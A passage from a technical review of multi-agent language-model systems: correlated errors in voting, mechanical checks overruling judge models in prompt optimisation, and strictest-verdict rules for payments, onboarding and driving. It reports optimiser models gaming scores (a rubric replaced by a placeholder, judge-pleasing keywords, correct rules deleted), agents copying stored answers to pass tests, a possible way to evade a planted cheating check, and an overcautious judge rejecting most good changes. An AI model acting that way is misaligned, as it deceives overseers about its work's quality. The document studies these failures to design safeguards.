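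Reading the reasoning cannot help when no agent has the right answer. Yang and colleagues also tested three agents on two sets of factual questions, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. None of the three was right in 83.1% of the majority vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. When all three agreed, their answer matched the accepted one in only 37.56% of cases on MuSiQue and 77.07% on TriviaQA. AgentAuditor leaves unanimous answers alone because it has no other branch to choose. A coordinator that can write its own answer might correct some of them, but a rule like DarkForest's would reverse the correction.

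When the agents disagreed, the auditor's replacement for the vote's answer was right only 25.8% of the time on MuSiQue and 38.8% on TriviaQA. Accuracy still rose by 4.4 and 3.5 points, because the vote had been right in only about one in nine of those cases on MuSiQue and one in eight on TriviaQA. Some of those votes were three-way splits, where a rule that needs two supporters would not have applied.

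### Which agreements to check

When a team can verify only some of the agreed answers, starting with the close votes is sometimes a mistake. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this is so in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, using a mathematical model and no actual language models. In the model, nine agents vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time on ordinary cases. In 10% of cases the agents rely on the same faulty evidence, which raises their error rate to 80% in one version and 90% in another. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time replaces the majority's verdict in about a quarter of all cases.

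| Cases the verifier checks | Final error, 80% version | Final error, 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random votes | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Votes with the largest expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

The order changes because unanimous votes are wrong more often in the 90% version. On an ordinary case, all nine agents are right with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. In the 80% version, faulty evidence makes all nine wrong with the same probability, so 10% of unanimous votes are wrong, which is the share of cases with faulty evidence. In the 90% version, faulty evidence makes all nine wrong 39% of the time, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. In that version, the verifier does the most good by checking unanimous votes first.

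The three-agent example behaves the same way. With the misconception, a unanimous answer is right about 76% of the time and a two-to-one answer about 97%. An engineer who required unanimity to make the rule safer would keep only the less accurate overrides.

Measurements on real models look less extreme. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous, and their majority was right 63.1% of the time when any of them dissented. On TriviaQA the figures were 77.1% and 44.0%. Unanimous answers were more often right in both sets of results, but unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend measuring the majority's error rate at each vote margin, on cases with trusted answers, to find out which pattern a system follows.

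The verifier also has to avoid making the same mistake as the agents. When faulty evidence always misled the verifier too, checking every case in the 80% version gave an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than checking none.

### The coordinator can follow the crowd

A coordinator reads the agents' answers before it decides, so it can repeat their mistakes. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinator the answers and arguments of five other agents. They varied how many of the five were instructed to argue for the same wrong option. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4o as coordinator was right 53.83% of the time when none of the five were misleading, 41.17% when three were, and 19.50% when all five were.

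The effect also appeared in o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Ko and colleagues gave it questions about race and ethnicity where the passage did not contain the answer, so the right response was "unknown". Its accuracy was 98.60% with two misleading agents, 66.77% with three and 27.76% with five.

These conditions were harsh. The misleading agents argued for a wrong answer on purpose, and the coordinator had little room to push back because its prompt required an answer based on their responses, with no explanation. The models are also old by current standards. Still, GPT-4o did better than a majority rule would have. When three of the five agents backed the same wrong option, it answered about two in five questions correctly. A majority rule would have returned the wrong option whenever those three agents followed their instructions.

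Other results from the same study favour a fixed check. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single misleading agent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, a Qwen2.5 coordinator's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions whose passage contained the answer. In another case, a smaller Qwen2.5 coordinator rejected four agents' right answer because a more capable fifth agent argued for a wrong one. A rule that counts answers would have restored the right answer in that case, because it ignores how long or persuasive an argument is.

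The risk from shared mistakes therefore depends on the coordinator as well as the agents. If the coordinator makes the same mistake as the agents, the final answer is wrong with or without the rule. In the worked example, a coordinator that shared the misconception on all 150 questions could be right on at most 84% of the agreed answers, so the rule would lower its accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The rule could lower accuracy much more if the coordinator did not share the misconception. Shared mistakes may have limited the harm in DarkForest, whose default coordinator was the same Qwen2.5 model as one of its agents.

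### What calibration can and cannot correct

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may share training data, and DarkForest corrects for this in two ways. It uses the past accuracy of each pattern of agreement, and it gives less weight to agents that tend to repeat each other. In the worked example, testing the agents on enough questions with known answers would show that unanimous answers are right only 76% of the time.

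DarkForest would not use that discovery, though, because it always assigns a belief of 1 to a unanimous answer. An engineer could fix this by comparing the pattern's past accuracy directly with a threshold. A threshold of 80% would then stop the rule from imposing unanimous answers.

That would also stop it from restoring the many unanimous answers that are right. The 76% is an average over questions where the agents share a misconception and questions where they don't, so it can't be used to tell which kind the current question is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of judge models, similarly distinguishes judges that fail together everywhere from judges that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup of cases. Keeping separate records for each subject could help with subgroup failures, if the engineer knows which subjects to separate and has enough known answers in each.

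Even a perfect measurement of the average correlation would not show how often agreeing agents are right. Suppose the agents share no misconception, but half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each agent gets 99.4% of the easy ones and 40.6% of the hard ones right, and their errors are otherwise independent and spread over nine wrong options. As before, each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.41. But an answer that at least two agents give is now right about 92% of the time instead of 83%, because the agents usually give different wrong answers to the hard questions.

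*Odds Law* (2026) proves a related result, that majority voting in very large groups fails as often as a shared cause pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. If no shared cause does that, correlation only slows the vote's convergence to the correct answer. In the misconception example, a thousand agents who shared the misconception would still get 15% of the questions wrong.

Checking the models' confidence may not reveal a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four GPT and Claude models on 46 GPQA science questions. All four missed the same six questions, and the wrong answers that GPT and Claude shared tended to be high-confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

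Kohli tested whether better weights could make up for correlated errors. Weighting the nine models by their accuracy on questions with known answers raised the majority's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual score and the score predicted for independent models. Weights based on the correlations themselves closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Unlike DarkForest's agents on MATH, Kohli's models had similar error rates, from 28% to 36%, which gave little basis for weighting one model above another.

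DarkForest is also limited by the number of questions with known answers. If its 100 calibration questions followed the worked example, all three agents would agree on about 62, but each pair would agree against the third on only about 10. When a pattern of agreement is too rare, DarkForest uses a default value, which contains no information about those particular agents.

Wrong agreement is harder to study in better models because they make fewer mistakes. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated questions while a judge model scored how closely their positions matched, from 0 to 1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average score was 0.95 when the group's answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so high agreement did not help identify correct answers. On GSM8K, the average was 0.38 for wrong answers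 and 0.85 for right ones. But each calibration set had only 40 questions. Accuracy was about 94% on MMLU and 97% to 99% on GSM8K, so the averages for wrong answers probably came from two or three questions on MMLU and perhaps one on GSM8K.

An engineer could skip the correlations and test the override directly on cases where the agents and the coordinator conflict, but that requires even more questions with known answers. At the override rates Li and colleagues observed, 100 calibration questions would contain about 14 such conflicts on MATH and 8 on LegalBench.

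## Mechanical checks that outrank a model's approval

A rule like DarkForest's relies on the other models' answers. A veto, which only refuses a decision, can instead use evidence other than a model's opinion, such as the number of edits in a text or a test result.

PROCTOR is a production system that improves prompts automatically. One language model rewrites the instructions that another model works from, and a judge model approves or rejects each rewrite. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of such work on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. PROCTOR is built around checks in ordinary code that can reject a rewrite, and the judge's approval can't override a rejection.

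### A prompt that scored better without its rubric

The design responds to incidents like one in an early prototype, where an optimising model replaced a whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. It was rewriting the instructions that another model used to rate codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The aim was to bring those ratings closer to the reference ratings, from which they differed by 0.96 points on average.

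Without a rubric in its prompt, the rating model returned prose with no scores. The code that read its replies recorded a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. The average error fell to 0.92, so the selection rule promoted that prompt as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

The error fell because 3 is a safe guess. Suppose the reference ratings for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, and the model gives 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33. Giving every codebase a 3, without looking at the code, cuts the error to 0.67.

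Other evaluation software has similar faults. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) audited benchmark graders and found unreported defaults that pick a random or fixed option when the code can't read an answer. In one benchmark, some versions of the grader kept the first matching letter in a reply and others kept the last, which changed a reasoning model's score by 9.5 percentage points. *Position* (2026), a paper on the reliability of evaluation scores, describes a mismatch between two programs that caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. Ordinary software tests didn't reveal the mismatch.

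In Wahi's prototype, tracking the share of replies with readable ratings would have exposed the placeholder, because that share would have dropped sharply. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) found that a judge model's scores stayed high while many of the answers were not valid Python, and it recommends reporting the share of answers that parse alongside any judge score.

### How a patch gets through

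PROCTOR splits the work among several models. A critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses what went wrong, but may not propose new text. An optimiser turns the diagnosis into a patch, which is a small set of edits to the prompt. The judge, which Wahi calls the Teacher, grades the patch on whether it generalises, preserves the prompt's structure, stays concise and gives instructions the target model can carry out. None of these three has tools. A separate orchestrator runs the checks and tests, and applies the patches.

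The acceptance rule is short:

```
if not mechanical_checks(patch):      refuse
elif not judge_approves(patch):       refuse
else:
    apply(patch)
    if new_pass_rate < old_pass_rate: undo(patch)
```

A patch takes effect only if both the code and the judge accept it. If either rejects it, the optimiser receives the reason and can try again, up to three times. If the pass rate falls, the optimiser also gets a diagnosis of the newly failed cases and can try to repair the patch. When the attempts run out, the system restores the last good prompt.

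Wahi acknowledges that retries have a drawback. The optimiser remembers the judge's earlier objections, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may suit this judge better without being a better patch.

Four mechanical checks run before the judge sees anything:

- The example cap allows one new worked example per patch, because an optimiser can memorise test cases by copying them into examples.
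- The edit cap allows two edited instructions, or five if the critic has said that the prompt needs restructuring.
- The tool scan refuses added text that tells the target model to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- The parse-and-contract check requires that the patched prompt still parses and that its declared output format hasn't changed.

The parse-and-contract check would probably have stopped the placeholder, since the rating fields were missing along with the rubric. The pass-rate test relies on the score, so it would not have stopped the placeholder on its own. The critic model can raise the edit cap from two to five, so the cap is not entirely fixed.

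The tool scan guards against a fault that Wahi saw in practice. Four cases timed out because a prompt told a model without tools to read a reference file. The optimiser added an instruction to skip the file, but placed it below the original one, and only two cases recovered. All four passed once the new instruction was placed at the top and marked as taking priority. A pattern match on the patch doesn't depend on the order of the model's instructions, though it recognises only the phrasings on its list.

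These checks run before the judge, so the judge usually hasn't approved a patch that fails them. In practice, the code overrules the judge's approval at the last step, when the measured pass rate falls.

### Thirteen interventions

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 iterations across ten test suites.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the target model to use tools | 3 |
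| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest agent can pass | 1 |

The total slightly overstates how many bad patches the checks stopped. It includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi reports that the selection rule promoted that prompt and a person caught it. It also includes the impossible pass, which exposed agents that were copying stored answers. Their copying made a score invalid, but it was not a bad patch. Without these two cases, the rules stopped 11 patches, five before application and six after measurement.

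The judge had approved all six of the patches that were reversed after measurement. The worst lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which is consistent with a fall from eight passes to three in the smallest suite, which had nine cases. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by no more than one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Wahi doesn't give the size of the other five falls, and some may have been within that variation.

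These counts don't show how much the checks improved the prompts. Measuring that would require knowing how many good patches the checks refused, or running the same optimiser without them, and Wahi reports neither.

### Why test what a judge has approved?

The six reversals suggest that a judge can't reliably predict an edit's effect from its wording. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested this on "skills", reusable instructions that an agent loads before a task. When a judge model scored finished skills, its ranking matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at judging single edits. The correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.39 on 21 edits to spreadsheet skills, which chance could produce in so small a sample, and about zero on 24 edits to skills for biomedical programming.

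In one run, the judge predicted that two edits would do harm. One raised the test score by 10 points. The other, which changed "create a summary file when one is required" into an order to create one every time, lowered the score by 5. The tests had 17 to 40 tasks, so the measured changes were also noisy, which would weaken the correlation even for a good judge.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of gate by running the same optimiser with three ways of accepting changes: a check against known answers, a judge model without those answers, and random choice.

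| Gate | Final score, mathematics | Final score, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 0.363 | 0.908 |
| Random choice | 0.350 | 0.875 |
| Judge model | 0.238 | 0.825 and 0.842 (two judges) |

On average, the judges did worse than random choice on both tasks, but each average covers only two or three runs, and the ranges for random choice and the 0.825 judge overlap on the factual questions. That judge accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected 44% of the good ones. Excessive caution can therefore prevent most of a system's progress, even when every rejection looks safe.

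Chen and colleagues explain the mathematics result with a simple model. A judge without the answer has to solve the question itself and approves answers that match its own. If it is right with probability *c* on questions with *k* options, and spreads its mistakes evenly across the wrong options, it approves a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1). The main judge in their study solved 26.7% of the five-option mathematics questions, so it would approve 26.7% of right answers and 18.3% of wrong ones. Even that small difference can disappear if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

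PROCTOR's judge instead reads patches and leaves correctness to the tests. It can catch things that the code can't. For example, a rule about contract length might come from a published standard, or the optimiser might have inferred it from three failed cases. The wording could be identical, so no pattern match would tell the two apart.

Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve the model that rated codebases, which might have removed the need for a veto. The model initially matched the reference rating on 25 of 54 codebases, and four rounds of changes to its rubric left it between 23 and 25. Asking for the explanation before the score raised that to 28. Wahi concludes that restricting what a model can do works better than giving it advice, but a net gain of three codebases is little evidence for that, especially since a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

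A stronger argument for fixed checks is that they can use facts missing from the text the judge reads. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) reports a case in which two frontier models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher. The agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on, which even a very good judge could not have learned from the answer alone. A fixed check of the agent's activity log found this and gave the answer 0.

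### What a rising pass rate can hide

PROCTOR keeps a patch if the pass rate stays the same or rises, so it keeps a patch that fixes three cases and breaks three others. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule, which kept any edit that raised the total score, across five benchmarks and four models. The accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the items the earlier version had solved.

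The proposed alternative separately counts the items an edit fixes and those it breaks, limits the share of solved items that the edit may break, and requires fixes to outnumber breaks by more than chance would explain. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, five or more fixes among eight changed items would happen 36% of the time, so five fixes and three breaks aren't convincing. Eight fixes and no breaks would happen 0.4% of the time. With this rule, the final score rose in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, by 8.7 points on average.

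Most of PROCTOR's suites are too small for that test. At the usual 5% level, an edit that breaks nothing still needs at least five fixes to pass. The nine-case suite had only one failing case, so no patch could pass. A limit on the number of breaks is easier to apply. *GRASP* (2026), another system that edits an agent's skills, requires more fixes than breaks and sets such a limit.

The pass rate also depends on whether the answer key is correct. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a faulty data pipeline had labelled some non-compliant clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the scoring code counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score improved. An acceptance rule based on the pass rate would keep that patch, and none of the four mechanical checks tests for this kind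 of error.

The pass rate also depends on model opinion. For the contract suites, a judge model decides whether each output meets a written requirement. For the compliance suites, code checks the verdict and the quoted text, but a judge model compares the agent's explanation with the human reviewer's. This judge was more likely to pass explanations that used certain terms, and the optimiser learned to fill every explanation with them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Only the comparison of the two pass rates is a fixed check here, although Wahi calls all the gates deterministic.

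Replacing those judges with more rules would introduce other errors. PROCTOR's check on quoted text counts the words that appear in both the agent's quotation and the reviewer's, divides by the number that appear in either, and requires at least 0.5. If the reviewer quotes a 40-word passage and the agent quotes only the 15 words that matter, the agent scores 0.375 and fails, even if a lawyer would accept its quotation.

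Researchers who train models on mathematics also have to choose between rule-based and model-based graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders often reject correct answers, especially from stronger models, while model-based graders are more accurate on fixed tests but easier for the model in training to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, describes a comparison where the rule-based grader's errors limited the final result, while the model-based grader's errors let the reward stop tracking correctness after about 450 training steps. An overly strict rule rejects some good work, but a model in training can't increase its reward by learning to trigger those rejections.

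### Frozen cases and an impossible one

To detect memorisation, PROCTOR sets aside some test cases at the start and never shows them to the critic, the optimiser or the judge. After each iteration, the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on these held-out cases. If the pass rate rises on the other cases but not on the held-out ones, the system records a warning but does not reject the patch.

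Seven of the ten suites have no frozen set because they have fewer than 20 cases. The best evidence comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 frozen ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and the result of one case can change between identical runs.

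The guard against cheating began as a faulty case in a 47-case contract suite. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reading would produce. Agents with access to files passed all 47 cases by copying the expected answers from stored results of earlier tests, and their pass on the faulty case revealed the copying. Without tools or stored results, the same set-up passed 68.1%.

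Wahi now plants such a case in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. Checking the planted case by itself would be stricter, since an agent could copy that answer but avoid the audit by failing another case. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks by altering their tests so that a model can pass only by cheating. An agent could evade the check by recognising the planted case and deliberately failing it, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

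### What each check costs

Wahi recorded all the tokens used in one run on the 100-case suite. The critic, optimiser and judge together used about 15,000 tokens, and the mechanical checks added almost nothing to the total. Running the test suite used about 45 million tokens, 3,000 times as many as the critic, optimiser and judge combined.

It therefore makes sense to run the coded checks first and the tests last. Rejecting a patch with the coded checks saves nearly all the resources an iteration would use. The judge uses so few resources that stopping even one bad patch in a few thousand justifies running it, provided it doesn't reject many good ones. But the check that reversed the judge six times uses by far the most resources, so this kind of veto adds much more overhead than DarkForest's, which added almost none.

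No check fired in that run. The patch passed the mechanical checks, the judge accepted the first draft, and the pass rate did not fall. Wahi calls this the ordinary case and compares the checks to insurance.

### Rules that the models were not told

Two of the 13 interventions came from a mismatch between PROCTOR's instructions and its code. The shared instructions allowed the optimiser three new examples and four edits per patch, while the code allowed one example and two edits. The code could therefore refuse a patch that followed the instructions exactly, and both example-cap refusals fit this pattern. These refusals only forced a retry, but they are weak evidence that the patches were bad. Engineers could prevent such refusals by storing the limits in one place and generating both the instructions and the check from them.

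Because of a similar gap, one small experiment supports fixed rules less strongly than it first appears to. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had a team of models try to get a sales meeting with a simulated customer. Fixed text patterns decided whether the customer agreed, and a model only worded the replies. By the third message, the customer demanded that the sellers follow a link and sign a confidentiality agreement, which the sellers' rules forbade. Code then detected the deadlock.

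| What happened after the deadlock | Meetings |
|---|---|
| The run ended | 0 of 5 |
| Code cleared the sellers' history and sent a fixed message | 5 of 5 |
| Code cleared the history, a model wrote a message and code checked it | 5 of 5, all with the fixed message as a replacement |

In the last version, the check rejected all five model-written messages because they lacked required phrases, although a judge model had approved four of them. The code sent the fixed message each time instead, and the customer agreed.

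This proves little about the quality of the messages. Nakatsu and Wang knew the customer's acceptance rule and wrote the fixed text to satisfy it, and they call the experiment a test with a known solution. The same text would have won a meeting under that rule as the opening message. The comparison with 0 of 5 is also uneven, because those runs stopped at the deadlock, before the models could send another message.

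The model that wrote the refused messages had not been told to present the service as extra research capacity, which was one of the requirements. The judge's instructions mentioned that idea but did not list the accepted phrases. The check was also stricter than the customer, recognising three ways of describing overworked analysts to the customer's eight, and five ways of describing extra capacity to the customer's seven. Some of the refused messages might therefore have succeeded, but Nakatsu and Wang neither sent them nor kept their text.

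The experiment shows that a judge model can approve a message that lacks wording the code requires. If the exact words matter, as in a legal notice, a pattern match is the better test and a fixed text is the safer fallback. For an ordinary sales message, the five refusals may only mean that the model used different words.

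## Rules that can only make the outcome more cautious

PROCTOR's checks have two outcomes, applying a patch or refusing it. A payment desk has at least three, since it can release, hold or block a payment. These outcomes have an agreed order from least to most strict, so code can combine the verdicts of any number of rules and models by taking the strictest one, and no rule or model can make the outcome less strict than another's verdict.

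Access-control software used this principle long before language-model systems did. The standards body OASIS (2013) defines a "deny-overrides" rule in version 3.0 of XACML, its language for writing access policies. When several policies apply to one request, a single "Deny" overrides any number of "Permit" decisions. Version 1.0 already had a form of this rule.

If the software can't evaluate a policy, perhaps because information is missing, the policy's result is "Indeterminate" rather than "Deny". If the policy could have denied the request, the error stops any "Permit" from taking effect, and the combined result is also "Indeterminate" unless another policy denies the request. If the policy could only have permitted the request, a "Permit" from another policy still stands.

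Handschuh and colleagues extend this in a pattern they call the "Fail-Safe Union", where one source is a language model. If the model doesn't answer, or answers with a word outside the agreed list, the code counts that as "hold". Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, similarly rank verdicts on AI agents' actions from strictest to least strict: block, ask the user to confirm, send the agent feedback, allow. Some of their guardrails are models, but fixed code picks the strictest verdict, so the system doesn't need another model to settle disagreements.

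### One payment through the rules

The catalogue contains a short program for the payment desk. Its rules use the structured fields to block payments to payees on the blocked list, hold payments above 5,000, and release the rest. The model reads only the purpose line and answers "release", "hold" or "block". It is instructed to answer "hold" when unsure.

One example is a payment of 8,400 to a payee who is not on the blocked list. In the purpose line, the requester asks for a transfer today, claims that the chief executive approved it by phone, and tells the clerk not to call back. The rules return "hold" because the amount is over the limit. The table shows the final outcome for each possible model reply. The last column shows the outcomes for the same payment with the amount changed to 4,800, which the rules alone would release.

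| Model's reply | Payment of 8,400 | Payment of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hold | Release |
| Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Block | Block | Block |
| None, or a word outside the list | Hold | Hold |

If the model misses the fraud, the limit still catches the larger payment, but nothing catches the smaller one. The union catches a problem only if at least one source detects it, so it works best when the sources check different things. As in Temporal's example, text planted to fool the model doesn't change the rules' verdict.

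The program records which source set each outcome, so the person reviewing a held payment can see why it was held. The design handles blocked payments less well, because the model can block a payment by itself, no rule can lower that verdict, and only held payments go to a person. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern only where a cautious outcome is not final. An engineer could meet that condition by letting the model answer only "release" or "hold".

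### Union and floor

In the strict union, the rules and the model can each tighten the outcome. With a floor, policy alone sets the minimum. The code is almost the same:

```
union:  outcome = strictest(rules, model)     no usable reply: model = hold
floor:  outcome = strictest(policy, model)    no usable reply: outcome = policy
```

The union and the floor do the same thing as long as the model gives a usable reply. During an outage, the union stops every release, while the floor lets the system continue with the rules alone. Handschuh and colleagues prefer the floor where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the problems the rules alone would miss. They also want the outcome marked to show that the model was absent.

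Either guarantee fails if the code mishandles even one kind of missing answer. In one of the hackathon entries that Handschuh and colleagues examined, the code recorded a reply it couldn't parse as "clean". In their own program, if a payment has no amount and the payee isn't on the blocked list, the rules return no verdict and the model decides alone. They point out this gap and advise adding a cautious default.

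There seems to be a second gap when the model returns a well-formed reply but leaves the verdict empty. The rule for silence doesn't apply because the call succeeded, and the rule about unknown words has no word to reject. That leaves only the rules' verdict, so the program could release a payment that the model never assessed.

### Invoices that nobody should pay

The best figures for a strict union come from an invoice-payment agent that entered the same hackathon, in October 2026. The agent ran on Apertus v1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters. Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from result files in the agent's repository and did not rerun the test.

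The first set had 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should not have paid. The builders ran a second set of 600 such invoices blind, before they added some of the checks.

| Bad invoices paid | First set (of 300) | Blind set (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 (59%) | 337 (56%) |
| Code checks alone | 89 (30%) | 174 (29%) |
| Strict union | 0 | 29 (4.8%) |

The blind set is the better guide to how the agent would do on new invoices. The model alone and the code alone each did about as well on one set as on the other, which suggests that the sets were similarly hard. The fall from 4.8% to zero probably comes from the later checks, which the builders may have written after seeing what got through. Those checks may be a real improvement, but showing that would take another blind set.

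The 95% confidence interval for the first result, 0 to 1.3%, allows for luck in the choice of invoices, but not for checks that fit those particular invoices. If the true rate were still 4.8%, the chance of finding no bad payments in 300 invoices would be less than one in a million, so the drop wasn't just luck.

Even the blind result is much better than two unrelated checks would give. If the model's and the code's mistakes were independent, both would have passed about 16% of the bad invoices, or 98 of 600. They passed 29. Assuming the union combined the same decisions that each made alone, the model stopped 145 of the 174 bad invoices that the code let through, or 83%, compared with 44% of bad invoices overall. Agents that read the same question tend to fail together, as the nine models in Kohli's test did. Here the code and the model tended to miss different invoices, probably because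 they were good at different kinds of problem.

On the first set, the union held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. Five extra holds matter little next to stopping 178 bad payments. But 60% of the invoices in that set were bad, and in most accounts the share is far lower.

Suppose 100 in 100,000 invoices are bad. At the rates measured on the first set, the model alone would hold about 1,000 good invoices and the union about 3,500. At the blind-set rates, the model alone would pay 56 of the bad invoices and the union 5. The union would therefore hold about 49 more good invoices for each additional bad payment it stopped. That could still be worthwhile, since a hold delays payment by a day and a fraud loses the whole amount, provided that whoever reviews the 3,500 good invoices still notices the bad ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on counts of 2 and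 7.

### A minimum set by policy

In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a floor in Governed APA, a system that handles paperwork for new employees. A model chooses one of three compliance routes for each person: standard, enhanced or human approval. Under human approval, the system doesn't grant sensitive access until someone approves it.

Ordinary code computes the floor from three fields in the employee's record:

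```
high      = data_access == "high"
sensitive = seniority in ("manager", "executive") or employment == "contractor"

if high and sensitive:                     floor = "human approval"
elif high or employment == "contractor":   floor = "enhanced"
else:                                      floor = "standard"
```

The model receives the record and the list of routes, and must return a route, a confidence and a reason. If any of the three is missing, or the route is not on the list, the code uses the policy's own route. If the model's route is below the floor, the code raises it. Otherwise the code keeps the model's route. In one example, a supervisor is a contractor with high data access, and the model proposes "enhanced". The code changes this to "human approval" and logs both routes.

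If several policies apply, each sets a floor, and the system uses the strictest one. The final route can therefore never be less cautious than any of these policies requires, whatever the model proposes.

The test used 166 synthetic profiles, which a contact-centre company built from 50 help-desk tickets and judged realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of them. Pacella and colleagues compared the policy alone, two models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5 and llama3.1) without the floor, and the same models with the floor. Accuracy here means correctly deciding whether a profile needs human approval.

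| System | Accuracy | Required approvals missed (of 43) | Needless approvals (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, no floor | 74.1% | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with floor | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| llama3.1, no floor | 94.0% | 0 | 10 |
| llama3.1 with floor | 95.2% | 0 | 8 |

Without the floor, Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 people who needed approval. Its accuracy was still 74.1%, because it was right about the other 123, who didn't need approval. An engineer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that it got every approval case wrong.

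With the floor, neither model missed a required approval. No other result was possible, because the answer key and the floor come from the same policy. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this shared source and would prefer a future test in which compliance experts label the cases separately.

They regard the failure of the unguarded model as the real finding, and conclude that such systems shouldn't rely on prompts. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the prompt left out the policy and the model couldn't tell from the list of routes that a contractor with high data access needs approval, not just "enhanced" treatment. A careful human with the same information might have chosen "enhanced" too. None of the set-ups measured how often a model broke the rules when it had been given the policy, which an engineer would want to know before adding a floor.

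The model also contributed little to the final routes. In one run with Qwen2.5, the code raised 143 of the 166 routes, 43 of them to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced, so the model's choice stood in at most 23 cases. Pacella and colleagues accept that a plain rule would be enough for this decision, but argue that the model's freedom to go above the floor is useful elsewhere. Their test couldn't have shown such a benefit, because the answer key counted it as a mistake if a model asked for approval where the policy didn't require it, even if the person's record gave good grounds for concern.

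llama3.1 had the opposite fault and asked for too many approvals. The floor can't correct this, since it never lowers a route. The drop from 10 needless approvals to 8 must come from differences between runs.

The floor raised the share of profiles that got the same final compliance route in all three Qwen2.5 runs from 73% to 100%. This was mostly because the code changed "standard" to "enhanced" wherever the policy required at least "enhanced", so runs that had differed between the two now matched. The floor needed no extra model calls.

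A floor protects only the decision it covers. The same system lets the model choose each person's role profile without a floor, and Qwen2.5 matched the fixed rules for only half the profiles. The floor also depends on accurate records. If a clerk enters a contractor's data access as medium when it is high, the code enforces a minimum of "enhanced" instead of human approval.

### Seven rules for a following car

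*CoSafe* (Beti, Herghelegiu and Caruntu, 2026) applies one-way rules to driving. It combines dashboard-camera footage from two cars, so that the car behind can get information about a hazard that is clearly visible only from the car in front. An object detector looks for pedestrians and vehicles in both videos. A language model then uses the detections and measurements to rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical and recommend an action. Seven rules can raise the rating or make the action more cautious, but can't do the reverse.

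| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| The cars are less than 5 m apart and closing | Critical, emergency brake |
| They are closing faster than 5.5 m/s and the model recommends no change | Slow down |
| Time to collision is under 3 s | Critical (under 6 s, a rating below high goes up) |
| The images from the two cars match poorly | Mark as uncertain, and change "maintain" to "maintain with caution" |
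| Something may be hiding a hazard and the rating is low | Medium |
| Only one car detects a pedestrian and the cars are less than 15 m apart | High, prepare to stop |
| A combined motion score is above 0.9 | Critical (above 0.7, a rating below high goes up) |

Time to collision is the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed. Two cars 10 m apart and closing at 2 m/s have a time to collision of 5 seconds, so the third rule would raise a low or medium rating. When several rules apply, the strictest result counts.

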